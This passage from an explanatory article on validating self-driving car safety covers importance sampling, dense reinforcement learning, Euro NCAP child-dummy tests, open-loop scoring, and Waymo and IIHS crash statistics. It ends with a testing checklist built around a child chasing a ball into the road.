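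O'Kelly and colleagues used a program to decide which kinds of scene to simulate more often. It runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous few per cent, shifts the sampling towards similar scenes, and repeats. They tested an end-to-end driving model on a simulated highway where the surrounding traffic imitated recorded drivers. The program produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, which is a modest gain given how rare serious crashes are.

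Complex scenes are harder because the corrections are multiplied together. If a test alters 20 decisions by other road users and makes each of them twice or half as likely as in reality, the weight on a single run can range from a millionth to a million. A few runs then make up most of the total. Liu and Feng say this is why importance sampling has mostly worked only for short scenes with few moving objects.

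### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of altered decisions. They started with simulated traffic that behaves like recorded drivers, then trained a neural network to choose when a nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. The traffic behaves normally at all other moments and needs no correction, so each run has only a few weights to multiply.

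Training such a network suffers from the curse of rarity, because almost every moment in traffic is irrelevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues removed the irrelevant moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is what "dense" means here. Liu and Feng's theorem applies better to this task than to learning to drive, because an uneventful stretch of road contains almost no information about how to cause a crash.

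The experiment used a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on a highway track and an urban track. The car's software received data about simulated vehicles as though they were on the track. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. If the same gain applied to the 275 million miles, 2,750 to 275,000 miles would be enough.

However, the estimate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic. In the worked example, if a child follows one ball in 20 instead of one in 100, the true collision rate is one in 1,000 balls, and more sampling will not reveal the mistake. In addition, the trained agents in the study were vehicles, not pedestrians. To use the method for the ball and the child, an engineer would first have to measure how often and how soon children follow balls, rather than assume those rates.

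*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies the idea to tests in which the surrounding traffic adapts to the car being tested. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites it as a reason for giving test software a continuous measure of danger. No robotaxi company appears to have published a crash rate obtained this way.

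### A child dummy on a test track

Track tests use real brakes and cameras, which avoids doubts about simulated ones. The best-known tests come from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. In its obstructed-child scenario, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h, towards the middle of the approaching car's front. The scenario has no ball, and no published track protocol seems to include one.

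A car can pass such a test without anticipating the dummy. Suppose the dummy has to cover 2 metres between coming into view and reaching the middle of the car's path. At 5 km/h this takes 1.44 seconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels 16 metres. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and hard braking, the car needs 14.5 metres to stop, so it can stay at full speed until the dummy appears and still stop in time. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover the same 2 metres in 0.67 seconds, and the car would hit her at about 22 mph. The slow dummy is a fair test of emergency braking, but passing is little evidence that the car responds to a clue.

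To test the response to the ball, the engineer should measure the car's speed when the dummy comes into view. She also needs runs with the ball and no dummy, with the dummy and no ball, and with neither. If the car is going 17 mph with the ball and 25 mph without it, the ball caused the slowing. If it is going 17 mph in every run, it may be responding to the parked cars or to the track.

By the rule of three, 60 track runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence, so the runs are mainly useful for checking the simulator. The engineer can stage 60 of her simulated scenes on the track and compare the real and simulated cars' speeds second by second. If the real car starts braking 0.2 seconds later than the simulated one, she has to correct the simulator and repeat the 3,000 simulated runs.

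### Scoring against recordings

Scoring plans against a recording takes fewer resources than either method and uses real camera images. But it misses errors that build up over time, because each plan starts from the recorded situation rather than from where the network's earlier plans would have put the car.

Suppose a recorded driver slows from 25 to 17 mph over three seconds. The network brakes slightly too gently, losing 0.25 m/s less speed than the driver in each half-second. When it is scored against the recording, it starts each half-second at the driver's speed, so its error never exceeds 0.25 m/s. In a closed-loop test, it starts each half-second at its own speed, so the errors add up. After six half-seconds the car is 1.5 m/s too fast, at about 20 mph. If a child then appears 10 metres ahead, a car at 17 mph stops in time, but this one hits her at about 6 mph.

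Zeng and Dong warn that better accuracy against recordings doesn't necessarily make a car drive more safely. Conversely, the planner that Holtz and colleagues improved raised its success rate by 21 percentage points while its distance from the recorded path hardly changed. An engineer can reasonably use recordings to reject a bad version quickly, but should not rely on them to approve one.

### What the crash records show

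Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless crashes. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with police-recorded crashes of human drivers in the same places, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the human figure for injuries because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

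*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. It uses crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the government in those years, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

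| Source | Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The two studies handle unreported crashes differently but find closely matching reductions in injuries, which is strong evidence that the reduction is real. Part of it comes from empty cars, since 48% of the Waymos that crashed in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to be hurt. Empty cars can't explain the reduction in injuries to people outside the car. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had about 93. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from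 about 85% to 97%. Teoh and colleagues had only one pedestrian crash, too few to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo addresses the objection about old cars. Waymo reports that over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference. The average still includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

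The results apply only to Waymo. Its competitors don't publish enough mileage to calculate a rate. IIHS president David Harkey said in a statement published by Infobae that the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo has now driven nearly as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths, and the company says it needs more miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes.

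Waymo's crash record provides some evidence of how its cars handle a child who follows a ball into the road. At the assumed rate of one such event per million miles, the cars have encountered about 271. Even if all seven pedestrian injuries happened in these events, the cars would have avoided injuring the child at least 97% of the time. But the rate is a guess. If these events happen only once every 100 million miles, the cars have encountered two or three, which is so few that the crash record is almost no use.

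### A good average or no repeatable failure

A car can have a good average safety record and still be known to fail in one particular situation, which leaves open how much the average should count. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". Waymo argues that its fleet is large enough to regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, so its crash rates could not be so low if its cars handled these events badly.

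This is convincing for common dangers, but the average can completely hide a fault that affects only rarer ones. Suppose a car always hit the child behind the ball, and this happened once every 50 million miles. Five of Waymo's seven pedestrian injuries could then have come from that fault, and the company would still report a 93% reduction. Nothing suggests that they did. Infobae reports a similar complaint from Koopman, that overall safety figures can be used as publicity and to play down edge cases.

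Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a self-driving car's failure rate must be at least as good as the human one, and that a company should also remove unreasonable risks. Human statistics include crashes by people who drive drunk or text, and society doesn't accept those crashes as reasonable just because they are part of the average. Teoh and colleagues similarly caution that a crash rate below the human one doesn't make a fleet "safe".

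A repeatable failure differs from ordinary bad luck because every car runs the same software and will make the same mistake each time. Once the company knows what triggers the mistake, it can predict and prevent the next injury. In this example, the risk also falls on children who play near parked cars, while passengers get most of the benefit.

Still, taking the whole fleet off the road could do more harm than the fault. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If the fault injures one child every 50 million miles, stopping the service would cause about 155 injury crashes for each child spared, assuming human drivers took over all of those trips. The company can instead lower the cars' speed beside parked vehicles until it has a fix, which adds a minute or two to trips and keeps the rest of the safety benefit. The fleet's average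 safety record is a good reason to keep it driving, but not to leave a known fault in place when such a restriction is available.

### A checklist for the ball and the child

Under ISO 21448, an international standard for driving systems that can cause harm without an equipment fault, developers should find the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) treats edge cases as examples of these conditions. It also quotes an older definition by Koopman and others, under which a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it. A later software release can undo that work, so engineers should repeat the tests for every release.

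1. Write down the pass mark before testing. The car slows from 25 to 17 mph when the ball appears, and keeps slowing as it nears the gap between the parked cars.
2. Test on streets, children and balls that played no part in training. Use at least 3,000 runs, spread over as many streets as possible, and include children who come out three seconds or more after the ball. After any failure, fix the cause and draw new scenes.
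3. Run matching scenes with a plastic bag, with a ball and no child, and with an empty street, to confirm that the car slows because of the ball.
4. Measure false alarms on ordinary driving, and count gentle slowing and hard braking separately. If the car never brakes hard for a harmless object in 30,000 miles, the rule of three puts the rate below one per 10,000 miles.
5. Retest older skills one by one. If a test for each of 200 types of situation has a 5% chance of a false warning, about ten will seem to have got worse by luck. Run those ten again on new scenes before deciding.
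6. Hide the ball from the software and check that the speed limit for blocked views still slows the car.
7. Stage a sample of the simulated scenes on a track, and compare the real car's speed with the simulated one.
8. Release the software to a few cars first. At one ball per 10,000 miles, 100 cars driving 200 miles a day each would meet about 60 balls in a month. If they slow correctly for all 60, the failure rate is probably below 5%, and the company can extend the release.
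9. Keep measuring afterwards. All 3,000 cars would meet 3,000 balls in 50 days, enough to show whether they slow down, without waiting for a child to run out. Use a separate, slower model to search the recordings, since the car's own software can't log a ball it never detected, and follow up reports from schools and residents. Agree in advance how many missed balls will send the fleet back to the previous version.
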